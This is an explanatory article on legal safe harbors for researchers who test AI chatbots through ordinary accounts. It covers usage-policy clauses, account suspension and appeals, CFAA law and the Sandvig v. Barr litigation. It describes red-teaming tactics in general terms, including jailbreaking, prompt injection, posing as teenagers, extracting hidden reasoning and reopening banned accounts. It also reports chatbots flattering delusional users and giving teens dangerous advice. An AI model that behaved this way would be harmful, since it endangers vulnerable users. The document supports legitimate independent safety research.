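# Legal safe harbors for independent testing of AI services through ordinary accounts

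## Why outsiders test AI services through ordinary accounts

Independent testers of AI services examine chatbots and similar products made by companies they do not work for. Academics, journalists and campaign groups do much of this testing through ordinary accounts, with no special arrangement with the company and often without telling it. Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service, the contract between a company and its users, and with it a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Some useful tests break the terms or the policy, and the tester can then lose the account, be sued or, on some readings of computer crime law, be prosecuted. In 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies for safe harbors, which are promises to leave testers alone if they keep to stated conditions. A tester's protection today depends on what the tester did and on which company's promise or which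 country's law applies.

### Two ways into a hosted service

A hosted AI service runs on computers that the developer controls. The customer never holds the model, but sends text and gets text back. (Some developers publish their models for download. A researcher can run those on a private machine, where no company can suspend anyone.)

Most people use a hosted AI service through its consumer app, on the web or a phone. In the app, the company gives the model hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, and often adds moderation filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Customers can also use the programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and set options such as how random the answers should be. Researchers like the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but it also comes with an account and a contract, so using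 it does not avoid the legal questions.

Only the account holder sees an AI service's answers. Researchers can read public posts on a social network, and anyone can query a search engine, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that prominent generative models require accounts and that their outputs are not publicly visible. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds that the company can restrict those accounts. The company being studied therefore controls outsiders' access. Because outsiders cannot collect the answers a chatbot gave other people, they have to ask the questions themselves, and to learn what a different kind of customer would be told, they have to pose as that customer.

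### What an ordinary account shows

Developers grant some testers arranged access, which requires the developer to know the tester's identity. It ranges from free credits for academics to having outside assessors work inside the company, and it can provide much deeper access than a customer's account. But the developer picks the testers. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that connections to a company's staff help applicants get access, while some applicants never hear back.

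A developer that arranges access for testers also knows which accounts they are using. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cautions that companies may send different accounts to different variants of a model without disclosing it. Testers with arranged access therefore have to trust that they are getting the same product as customers. An unannounced test through an ordinary account requires little or no such trust.

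Anyone can buy access to the API, but its results can differ from what users get in the app. Wang and colleagues put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the web interface. They covered seven systems and nine standard tests, using eleven new accounts and a program that operated the websites. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and results were more consistent from one run to the next. For ChatGPT, the gap between API and app was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API and varying its settings shifted some results but did not reliably close the gap.

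The gap between the app and the API can be far wider for social behavior. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a user who is sliding into delusion or conspiracy thinking. They bought ChatGPT Plus subscriptions under new email addresses and ran 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another company's model played the troubled user, and research assistants pasted its lines into ChatGPT by hand for the app conversations. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar harmful behavior through the API as in the app. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did worse than the API.

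The change of direction matters more than the size of either gap, because a researcher could correct for an API that always made a chatbot look worse. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall measures), but the pattern held whichever grader the team used. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, similarly found that the sources displayed through the API are no proxy for the ones consumers see.

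### What an ordinary account hides

An ordinary account gives a tester only a shallow view of the service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on whether sellers of model access quietly substitute cheaper models, reports that a customer typically sees only the output text and sometimes a little data on the probabilities behind each word. The customer cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or the systems that serve it. When no answer appears, Longpre and colleagues note, an outsider struggles to tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined, or the app cut off the reply.

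Testers also cannot control which version of the model they are testing. Wang and colleagues had to match each app to the nearest API model by name and documentation, because companies do not generally reveal which version produced a given answer. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine providers and found that, even for API customers, only five document a way to stay on one dated version, and only two publish a list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. This problem affected Kirgis and colleagues, who tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and got opposite behavior.

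Updates to an AI service weaken any earlier finding as evidence of how the service behaves now. After CNN and a campaign group tested ten chatbots in late 2025 by posing as teenagers planning violence, several companies replied that they had since updated their products, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). An outsider without access to the old version cannot check what the update changed.

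### A test with teenage personas

The same group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), had run a better-known test of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, with two parts that are easy to confuse.

In the first part of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to a fictional 13-year-old in the United States. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. For each persona, the researchers prepared 20 prompts and recorded the screen during up to two hours of conversation. The only default setting they changed was the one that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. Two of the accounts received harmful advice within two minutes of registration, and the third within 20. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges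 and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before giving detailed, personalized plans (PBS carried the story as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

In the second part, which produced the headline number, CCDH sent the same 60 prompts to the API 20 times each and labeled 638 of the 1,200 responses, or 53%, as harmful. It used no teenage accounts for that count. Given what Kirgis and colleagues later found about GPT-4o, the model CCDH used in its account conversations, the 53% is poor evidence of how often a 13-year-old using the app would have received a harmful answer. It could be too high, though the two studies covered different things and nobody has measured the error. The account conversations are good evidence for a narrower claim, that a child could register without an age check and get dangerous advice from the real product the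 same day.

The researchers could only have learned that through the accounts. To do so, they had to give a false age and ask for things a chatbot should not provide.

### Audits, red teaming and good faith

One way testers use an account is to run an audit test, in which they send a service matched inputs that differ in one trait and compare the outputs. The questions can be harmless. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used three new ChatGPT accounts. In two of them, they expressed the typical views of a Republican or a Democratic voter on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They then asked the same eight questions on other subjects under each persona. The answers followed the politics that ChatGPT had inferred, with more about "economy" and "local" for one side and more about "democracy" and "global" for the other.

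Red teaming means trying to make a system produce output or behavior it should not. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has the owner's permission to attack. Longpre and colleagues also apply it to outsiders who test AI systems and may have no such permission. Companies dispute the boundary between red teaming and auditing. OpenAI, for example, described the methods of the CNN and CCDH test as adversarial tactics designed to get around its safeguards.

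Whether a test deserves protection usually depends on whether the tester acts in good faith. The US Justice Department defined good-faith security research in a 2022 policy on when its prosecutors should bring computer crime charges. Under that definition, the tester must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

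The first part of the definition fits AI testing poorly. A chatbot that flatters its owner when it talks to one party's voters may be biased, but nobody has broken into anything and there may be no security flaw to correct. Longpre and colleagues therefore broaden the definition beyond the department's text to cover any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Under their definition, good-faith research is testing done to find and fix such flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm.

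### What can happen to a tester

The mildest consequence is a blocked answer. The tester loses a data point, or gains one, if refusals are what the test measures.

A provider may also suspend the tester's account, which ends the test and can end unrelated work that depends on the same account. By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Government testers meet the same defenses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the testers encountered refusals, removed content and suspended accounts.

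A civil suit is much worse, and even a weak claim costs money to defend. The company could sue for breach of contract. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized computer access, or under the copyright rule against circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

Prosecution is the most serious outcome, and it is possible because many violations of the CFAA are crimes as well as grounds for a lawsuit. A prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, whatever the company wants. Longpre and colleagues could point to suspensions in AI research, but their evidence for the risk of lawsuits and prosecution was mostly researchers' fears and past legal action against people who test ordinary software.

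Two kinds of safe harbor protect testers from different risks. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that shields good-faith research from legal action if the tester meets stated conditions. A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind a prosecutor, so protection from prosecution has to come from a statute or the prosecutor's own policy. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict accounts used for good-faith research, or to restore them afterwards. A tester needs both kinds to be protected from legal action and from losing accounts.

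### A worked example

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot talks about its developer's owner differently depending on the user's politics. The team opens 20 pairs of ordinary accounts, and the two accounts in each pair are alike except for the political allegiance the user states. The team sends the same 100 scripted prompts from every account, 4,000 in all, and compares the answers within pairs. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next even when nothing else changes. With 20 pairs, the team can distinguish a real difference from this random variation far better than Karadal and Keküllüoğlu could with one account for each political persona.

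Five things that the team does matter legally:

1. **Invented profile details.** The users do not exist. Real volunteers would differ in much besides politics, which would spoil the comparison.
2. **Several accounts per person.** A handful of researchers runs all 40.
3. **Automation.** A script sends the prompts. Kirgis and colleagues managed 560 turns in the app by hand; this test needs about seven times as many.
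4. **Barred requests.** Most of the prompts are questions that any customer might ask. One batch seeks output that the usage policy forbids, such as misinformation, to see whether the chatbot refuses one side more readily than the other. With that batch the audit also becomes red teaming.
5. **Return after suspension.** Partway through, the company suspends some of the accounts. The team opens new ones and finishes the test.

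The first three follow from the experiment's design, and without them the experiment would be weaker or impossible. The fourth is a choice about what to ask. The fifth differs from the others because the team goes back in knowing that the company has shut it out.

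## What AI companies' terms forbid and how accounts are suspended

Each of the five acts in the worked example can break a contract with an AI company, depending on the company, whether the team uses the app or the API, and sometimes the team's purpose.

A customer accepts several documents at once. The terms of service cover accounts, payment and disputes, and require the customer to follow the usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for consumers and another for the businesses and developers who use the API, but each company applies a single usage policy to everyone.

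OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on January 1, 2026, apply to individuals who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which have their own version. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) date from November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have governed personal use of its chatbot, Claude, since October 8, 2025. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them.

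| | OpenAI: consumer app | Anthropic: consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated access | No automatic extraction of data or output | No bots or scripts unless Anthropic permits them | Both companies expect customers to use software |
| False details and multiple accounts | Accurate and complete registration details; no sharing of accounts | Correct, current and complete account details; no sharing; no extra accounts for certain purposes | Anthropic's rule on extra accounts still applies |
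| Bypassing safeguards | No bypassing of safety measures | No bypassing of guardrails without prior authorization | Same rules |
| Bulk extraction and rival models | No use of output to develop competing models | No scraping; no development of competing products or models | Both companies bar building rival models |
| Publishing results | No express ban; a separate publication policy applies | No express ban, but a clause on harm to Anthropic's reputation | OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking |

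### Scripts in the app

The consumer and API contracts differ most on automation. Anthropic bars consumers from accessing Claude "through automated or non-human means" but exempts anyone who uses an API key. OpenAI's consumer clause is slightly narrower, covering only automatic extraction of data or output. A script that typed prompts into ChatGPT while a person copied the answers would arguably comply.

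API customers have far more freedom. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's API agreement bars them from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", and collecting answers by software is the purpose of an API. (The agreement now in force dates from January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.)

A tester who wants to follow the contract can therefore either work by hand in the app or automate the test through the API. Working by hand limits the size of the test, while the API may not give the answers that the public gets. To compare the two sets of answers, Wang and colleagues used a program that operated the chatbots' websites, the kind of access that Anthropic's clause describes. A comparison on that scale would hardly be practical by hand.

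### Safety testing as a forbidden use

OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", followed immediately by "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define the first phrase, but it most naturally covers probing ChatGPT for dangerous behavior without an invitation, as CCDH did with its teenage personas. It could instead cover only using ChatGPT to look for weaknesses in someone else's software, since the same list bars customers from breaching other people's systems. The entry about OpenAI's own safeguards makes the broader reading more likely, and a cautious tester would have to assume it. The ban is probably not new, since OpenAI did not list it among the changes in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

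Later in the same policy, OpenAI allows customers to use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking". This permission appears in a passage about training rival models, so it probably does not override the ban on safety testing. If both provisions mean what they appear to mean, a team may compare how ChatGPT answers harmless questions from Republicans and Democrats but may not check whether it gives a 13-year-old advice on self-harm. The contract would then be strictest about the tests that matter most to the public. OpenAI can make exceptions case by case for "specific partners", but that is arranged access rather than testing through an ordinary account.

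Anthropic has no general ban on safety testing, but it prohibits users from intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorization. Its examples include jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model abandons its restrictions, and "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". It is unclear whether the clause applies when a tester asks directly for something harmful and Claude provides it. The tester has not bypassed any guardrails, but the quoted wording could still cover the request.

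Anthropic is more receptive to the results of such tests. It asks users to report outputs they think are inaccurate, biased or harmful, and states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Users with certain high-risk needs in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. This helps specialists whose legitimate work the safeguards obstruct, but is of little use to someone who wants to know what the ordinary safeguards let through.

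Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024. A Google help page with nearly the same name, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, classes attempts to circumvent safety protections as compromising the security of Google's services. Its example is prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model instructions meant to override its own. This puts a tester who tricks a chatbot in the same category as someone who attacks Google's computers.

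Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers often said they supported independent research but did not state when red teaming would break the usage policy. The complaint still applies, since OpenAI's phrase is undefined and Anthropic's is ambiguous.

### Publishing the results

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expressly forbids consumers from publishing test results. OpenAI gives customers any rights it has in the output and requires them to follow its separate policy on sharing and publication. Anthropic also assigns any rights it has in the output, but only "subject to" the customer's compliance with its terms. Anthropic could therefore argue that a tester who broke the automation clause never received those rights.

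Anthropic's broadest clause bars accessing or using its service in ways that the company reasonably believes expose it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report that Claude gives dangerous advice would damage Anthropic's reputation. A tester has a good argument that the clause does not apply, because publishing a report is not accessing or using the service. But Anthropic could reply that the tester used the service to produce the report. The word "reasonably" limits Anthropic's discretion somewhat.

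Google has a much more direct but narrow restriction. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which apply to unfinished products on its cloud service, bar customers from disclosing generated output to a third party without Google's written permission. The terms exempt a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash. A customer could test a preview product that is not on the list, but could not show anyone else the answers without that permission.

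Rules against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, can also affect publication. OpenAI bars customers from supplying training material for models intended as substitutes for its own, and counts scores, labels and rankings as such material. The ban covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies for training. Good research practice is to publish the prompts, answers and grades so that others can check them, but a rival developer could train on all three. The researcher's best defense is that they supplied the data for scrutiny and not for training, which OpenAI's wording probably supports but does not state explicitly.

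An April 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from developing competing models and from trying to extract or replicate any component of the service.

### From automated flag to suspension

OpenAI gave its fullest description of enforcement in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches files against known harmful material. When the systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI explains that automated systems can miss intent and nuance.

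Human review helps undercover testers less than it helps most users, because reviewers look for intent in the conversation and a well-made persona hides the tester's real intent. OpenAI also notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Testers who pose as teenagers planning an attack, as CNN and CCDH's did, could in principle trigger such a report if the persona were convincing enough.

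A warning often comes before a suspension. In *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, OpenAI lists attempts to get around filters and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the common reasons. An audit could trigger the second even if none of its prompts were objectionable, because hundreds of identical questions at regular intervals do not look like normal use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on how much violating activity occurs across the whole account. If several research groups share a university's API account, one group's red teaming could bring a warning for all of them.

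Anthropic can also throttle or limit a user whom it merely suspects of a violation. A restricted tester has less access and no longer sees what an ordinary customer would see. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may also train its models on conversations flagged for safety review, even when the user has opted out of training. A tester who repeats the same prompts months later may therefore be testing a model trained on the first round.

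Breaching the terms or the usage policy can lead to suspension, and OpenAI can also suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI or others. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If a study runs 40 accounts from one office, a single batch of prompts that triggers a ban could end the whole experiment. Neither company generally refunds payments.

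Google notifies users, in the product or by email, when it confirms a violation, and repeated violations have further consequences.

### Appeals

A suspended OpenAI customer can appeal through a link in the notification email or through an online form. On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI asks for "any relevant context or details regarding your usage", and a tester could explain the research there. Anthropic customers appeal through a form they reach by logging in with the banned account. Most banned consumers can also export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The export matters to a tester whose only copy of the results is in the chat history. Neither company's instructions list research as a ground for restoring an account.

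In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and roughly 1,000 reversals, a success rate of about 3%.

These rates are approximate because people can appeal in one period against a ban from another. Successful appeals may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more users, or because it reviewed appeals more generously. The figures show that a wrongly banned customer has some chance of regaining access, which matters to a tester with no contacts at the company. They do not include how many of the banned users were testers.

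In early 2024, AI companies disclosed less about how they enforced their policies. Longpre and colleagues examined the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They credited OpenAI and Anthropic with disclosing at least part of how they identified violations and enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. Anthropic has since added an appeals process and published enforcement counts, and OpenAI has described in some detail how it reviews violent content.

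Users' complaints suggest that practice can fall short of these published procedures. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer in Kazakhstan reported losing API access without warning in March 2026. The developer said OpenAI rejected the appeal within 24 hours and never named a violation. Another user, in *Account Deactivated* (2026), quoted an OpenAI message that upheld a "warning" and refused further appeals, although the account was fully deactivated. Neither person was testing the service, and people whose appeals went smoothly have little reason to post. But if the posts are accurate, a researcher cannot count on a warning before deactivation or an explanation afterward.

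### Suspensions on record

The best-known case of a tester being suspended is that of Reid Southen, an artist who examined the image generator Midjourney. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", producing images very close to copyrighted ones. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or justification. They say he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen coauthored their paper, so this is one side's version of the dispute.

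Longpre and colleagues add that Midjourney changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over research of this kind. The 2023 wording applied to customers who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property at a cost to Midjourney: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It did not mention research, but it could cover a tester who deliberately generates a famous film character to prove that the service will do it. Meta similarly reserved the right to end a user's license for Llama 2, a downloadable model, if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

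OpenAI's best-known warnings went out in September 2024 to users who had tried to uncover the reasoning of o1, a model that works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. OpenAI now has a written rule that customers must not try to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. An elaborate prompt designed to make the model repeat its hidden text probably involves at least one of these methods, but simply asking a model how it reached an answer does not obviously do so.

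In the clearest recent example, GAO auditors had accounts suspended during covert tests in spring 2026. Few named academics or journalists publicly reported suspensions in 2025 and 2026. Companies may rarely suspend testers or rarely notice them, or testers may prefer not to publicize a breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most suspensions they knew of to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check those cases.

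### Identity checks and controls on copying

Two newer kinds of enforcement could affect testers who have done nothing harmful, and the first is identity verification. Anthropic was introducing checks by April 2026, when TechRadar reported on them in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical government photo ID and use a camera. Anthropic may ask for this when someone tries to use certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. OpenAI also requires some users to prove their identity or age and may deactivate their accounts if they don't. In Italy, customers have 60 days to complete an age check.

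A researcher who opens a test account under an invented identity has no passport to match it. If the company asks for proof of identity, the researcher can either abandon the account or verify it under their own name. Verification tells the company who the tester is and lets it recognize a known critic's account, which makes the test less independent. A study that needs a 13-year-old's account would be even harder to run.

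The second risk comes from controls on distillation. Someone copying a model sends large numbers of systematic prompts, perhaps from several accounts, and saves every answer. An audit test looks much the same to the company. It is unclear whether either kind of control has caught researchers. None of the suspensions described above has a known link to identity checks or distillation, and Anthropic's figures do not break down bans by cause.

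A complaint on Google's developer forum shows that a user with no harmful purpose can lose access for breaking a technical rule. In *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, Vadim (2026) described losing access to Google's coding tools after connecting a third-party program to a paid account. Vadim was doing personal coding and had received no reply to an appeal more than a week later.

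### Evidence that the terms deter testing

The claim that such terms discourage research rests mainly on Longpre and colleagues, who drew on informal discussions among themselves and with their peers. They reported that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a method, then copy whatever that person did without penalty. They also reported that some choose milder tests, such as using text instead of more disturbing images, and that others share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which delays public warnings and makes the work harder to reproduce.

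These reports are plausible and come from people with direct experience, but they cannot show how common the behavior is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was skewed because it left out researchers who had decided against safety work or had been too worried about liability to begin. That omission alone would understate deterrence. However, the people describing the problem were campaigning for a remedy, and some had lost accounts themselves, which biases their reports in the other direction.

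The same paper also contains evidence of weaker deterrence. It cites dozens of published studies that attacked or tested AI models, including hosted ones, and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Much of the research focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's downloadable Llama models. Deterrence would lead researchers to prefer models that nobody can take away, such as Llama. But Llama was also free and easy to modify, and OpenAI had the most widely used chatbot, so researchers had other good reasons to choose both.

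Lax enforcement gives researchers limited reassurance. Under OpenAI's terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive the company's right to enforce it later. A university lawyer reviewing a proposed study has to consider what the company could do, and may stop a project the company would have ignored.

The existing evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the terms have made some researchers delay, narrow or keep quiet about their work. To estimate how much research has been lost, a survey would have to include people who abandoned tests and record their reasons.

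### The worked example under these terms

The invented profile details might not break any rule. Both companies require true details at registration, but researchers can state the political allegiance in the worked example during the conversation instead. If they register under their own names and then tell the chatbot that they are lifelong Republicans, their account information is still accurate. Anthropic also bars using Claude "to deceive any person", but the researchers would be deceiving a chatbot rather than a person. CCDH's testers, by contrast, gave a false age when they registered.

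Having several accounts per person is also not clearly a breach. OpenAI's consumer terms set no limit on the number of accounts. Anthropic prohibits multiple accounts when their purpose is to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar inputs that otherwise violate its policy. Using forty accounts to ask harmless questions would not break that rule, but using them to send the batch of forbidden prompts would. Both companies also forbid customers to share an account, which colleagues on a project may well do.

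Using a script to both send prompts and collect answers in either company's app clearly breaches that company's terms. Running the test through the API would avoid the breach, but the researcher would then be studying a different product.

The request for political misinformation is also risky at both companies. OpenAI could treat it as unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic could treat it as instructing the model to produce harmful output. Anthropic separately bans creating misleading political information. The team's best argument is that it wanted to see the chatbot refuse and never intended to spread the results, but these clauses make no exception for that purpose.

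Returning after a suspension breaks Anthropic's usage policy, which bars users from evading a ban through a new or existing account. OpenAI has no equally specific clause in its consumer terms, but it prohibits customers from circumventing "restrictions", which could well include a suspension.

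## Sandvig v. Barr and whether breaking terms of service is a crime

Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a private matter between the company and its customer. But for years the US Justice Department read the CFAA in a way that could make it a federal crime. Researchers who wanted to audit housing and job sites under invented identities challenged that reading in court. The terms they planned to break closely resemble those of today's chatbots.

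### The text and the penalties

The part of the CFAA that matters most to testers is the access provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)(C). It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every machine on the internet. The provision does not require damage, profit or an intent to defraud.

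Congress never defined "authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or change information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts often explain that "without authorization" covers outsiders who break in, while "exceeds authorized access" covers insiders, such as an employee who may use the computer but opens a file that is off limits.

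A first offense carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or if the information obtained was worth more than $5,000. The maximum is ten years after an earlier conviction under the statute. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties. Injured companies can also sue under the statute, for example if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

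The dispute over terms of service was largely about the meaning of the word "entitled". The Justice Department argued that a computer's owner gives people the right to obtain information from it, so the owner's explicit policies, including a public website's terms, determine when someone exceeds that right. The EFF, a digital rights group, said this reading would, for example, make it a federal crime for a researcher to register under a false first name on a job site with a "real name" policy.

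On the broadest reading of the law, website owners could decide what is a crime through their terms of service. Some websites' terms forbid users to disparage the site, and others require permission before anyone uses the site for research. A company could therefore make unwelcome research a crime by adding a sentence to its terms.

Prosecutors had already treated breaking terms of service as a crime when they charged Lori Drew, who had lied about her age and created a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. The jury acquitted her of the felony, which required proof that she had acted to further a tort. The judge then threw out her misdemeanor conviction, ruling in 2009 that the access provision would be unconstitutionally vague if it covered breaches of terms of service.

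### Planned tests of housing and job sites

Four academics and First Look Media Works, which publishes the news site The Intercept, sued the US attorney general in June 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented them. The plaintiffs argued that punishing their research would violate their constitutional rights. They wanted a court to rule before they risked prosecution, and did not claim that any prosecutor had threatened them.

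The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the plans in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the first of two major rulings in the case. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois wanted to know whether real estate sites showed different homes to people of different races. They were writing a program to create bots that would browse the web like a person. Each bot would invent several user profiles, behave in ways associated with a particular race, search for properties and record what the site displayed.

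Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University planned to study how job sites rank candidates. They would first collect demographic data from a random selection of real profiles, then pose as employers, search for candidates and record the rankings. They would also invent job seekers who differed by race, gender or other traits and have them apply for invented jobs. They would put a warning in the job titles to keep real people from applying, and delete the jobs and accounts when they finished.

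All of the plaintiffs planned to copy data automatically, which many of the sites prohibited. Many of the housing sites also banned bots, and all of the job sites banned fake profiles. The plaintiffs knew about these bans and had already begun some of the work, including parts that broke the terms.

Their lawyers compared these tests with paired testing, a long-established method for detecting discrimination offline. Two people who match in every relevant way except one trait, such as race, apply for the same home or job. If the landlord offers an apartment to the white tester and tells the Black tester that nothing is available, the difference is evidence of discrimination. The ACLU says in its case summary, *Sandvig v. Barr*, that courts and Congress have long encouraged such tests, and according to the EFF, the federal government runs them itself.

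Both methods depend on deception, because neither tester wants the apartment. Under the Justice Department's reading of the CFAA, a website could in effect make such deception a federal crime by banning it in its terms of service, whereas a landlord could not do so by posting a notice.

The comparison to paired testing supports some AI tests better than others. Sending a chatbot matched questions from invented users is the same experiment, and if the chatbot screens tenants or job applicants, the same civil rights laws may apply. Courts and Congress encouraged paired testing because it helped enforce those laws. A test for political favoritism or dangerous advice may be just as valuable to the public, but it doesn't have that history of official support.

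### The 2018 ruling

Judge John Bates issued his first major ruling on March 30, 2018. The government had asked him to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the researchers faced no real threat of prosecution. Its charging policy stated only that prosecution for violating terms of service alone "may not be warranted", and the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section said he did not "expect" such a case. Bates refused to rely on an official's prediction and let the researchers continue their lawsuit.

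Bates then interpreted the statute more narrowly than either side had. In his view, whether someone violates the access provision depends on what information they obtain, not on why or how they obtain it or what they later do with it. Congress had treated the offense as a kind of trespass, like entering a room the homeowner has declared off-limits.

Most of the plans were therefore legal under the CFAA. Copying data from a public page and publishing the results were just ways of using information the researchers were entitled to see. Bots only did faster what a person could do by hand, so it did not matter that the terms prohibited them.

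Bates made one exception, for Mislove and Wilson's fictitious accounts on job sites. An account would show them information that casual visitors could not see, so Bates treated the conditions for opening one as limits on access. Creating a false account and obtaining information through it would violate the CFAA. This was the worst part of the ruling for chatbot testers, because nearly all chatbot output is available only through an account.

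### Free speech under an invented identity

Because the statute covered the fictitious accounts, Bates had to consider whether punishing the researchers for creating them might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment applies to prosecutions because they are acts of government, but it doesn't restrain private companies, so a website can still delete a false account.

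The argument for the researchers began with *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a man who falsely claimed a military honor. The Court held that the Constitution can protect a lie if the speaker does not tell it to commit fraud or obtain money or something else of value. Mislove and Wilson would lie about who they were, but they would take only what the site offered to anyone who signed up.

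The government replied that a website is private property, like a shopping center whose owner may remove people handing out leaflets. Bates answered that "the Internet is different". The Supreme Court had recently treated social networks, including LinkedIn, as important places for public speech. Bates compared a website to a food truck on the National Mall. A customer may stand on the sidewalk and tell people in line that the food is terrible, but may not break into the truck at night to steal the recipes.

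Because the CFAA does not single out speech by its content, Bates applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to closely fit an important government purpose. He accepted that preventing theft and trespass by computer was important, but the government had offered no evidence that prosecuting people merely for giving false account details would help, and another part of the CFAA already punished harmful fraud. He therefore allowed Mislove and Wilson's free speech claim to proceed and dismissed the rest of the case.

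Judge Bates ruled only that the claim was plausible, at a stage when he had to accept the researchers' account of the facts. The ruling did not establish a constitutional right to open false accounts. Bates later acknowledged that he was poorly placed to predict what security risks such research might create.

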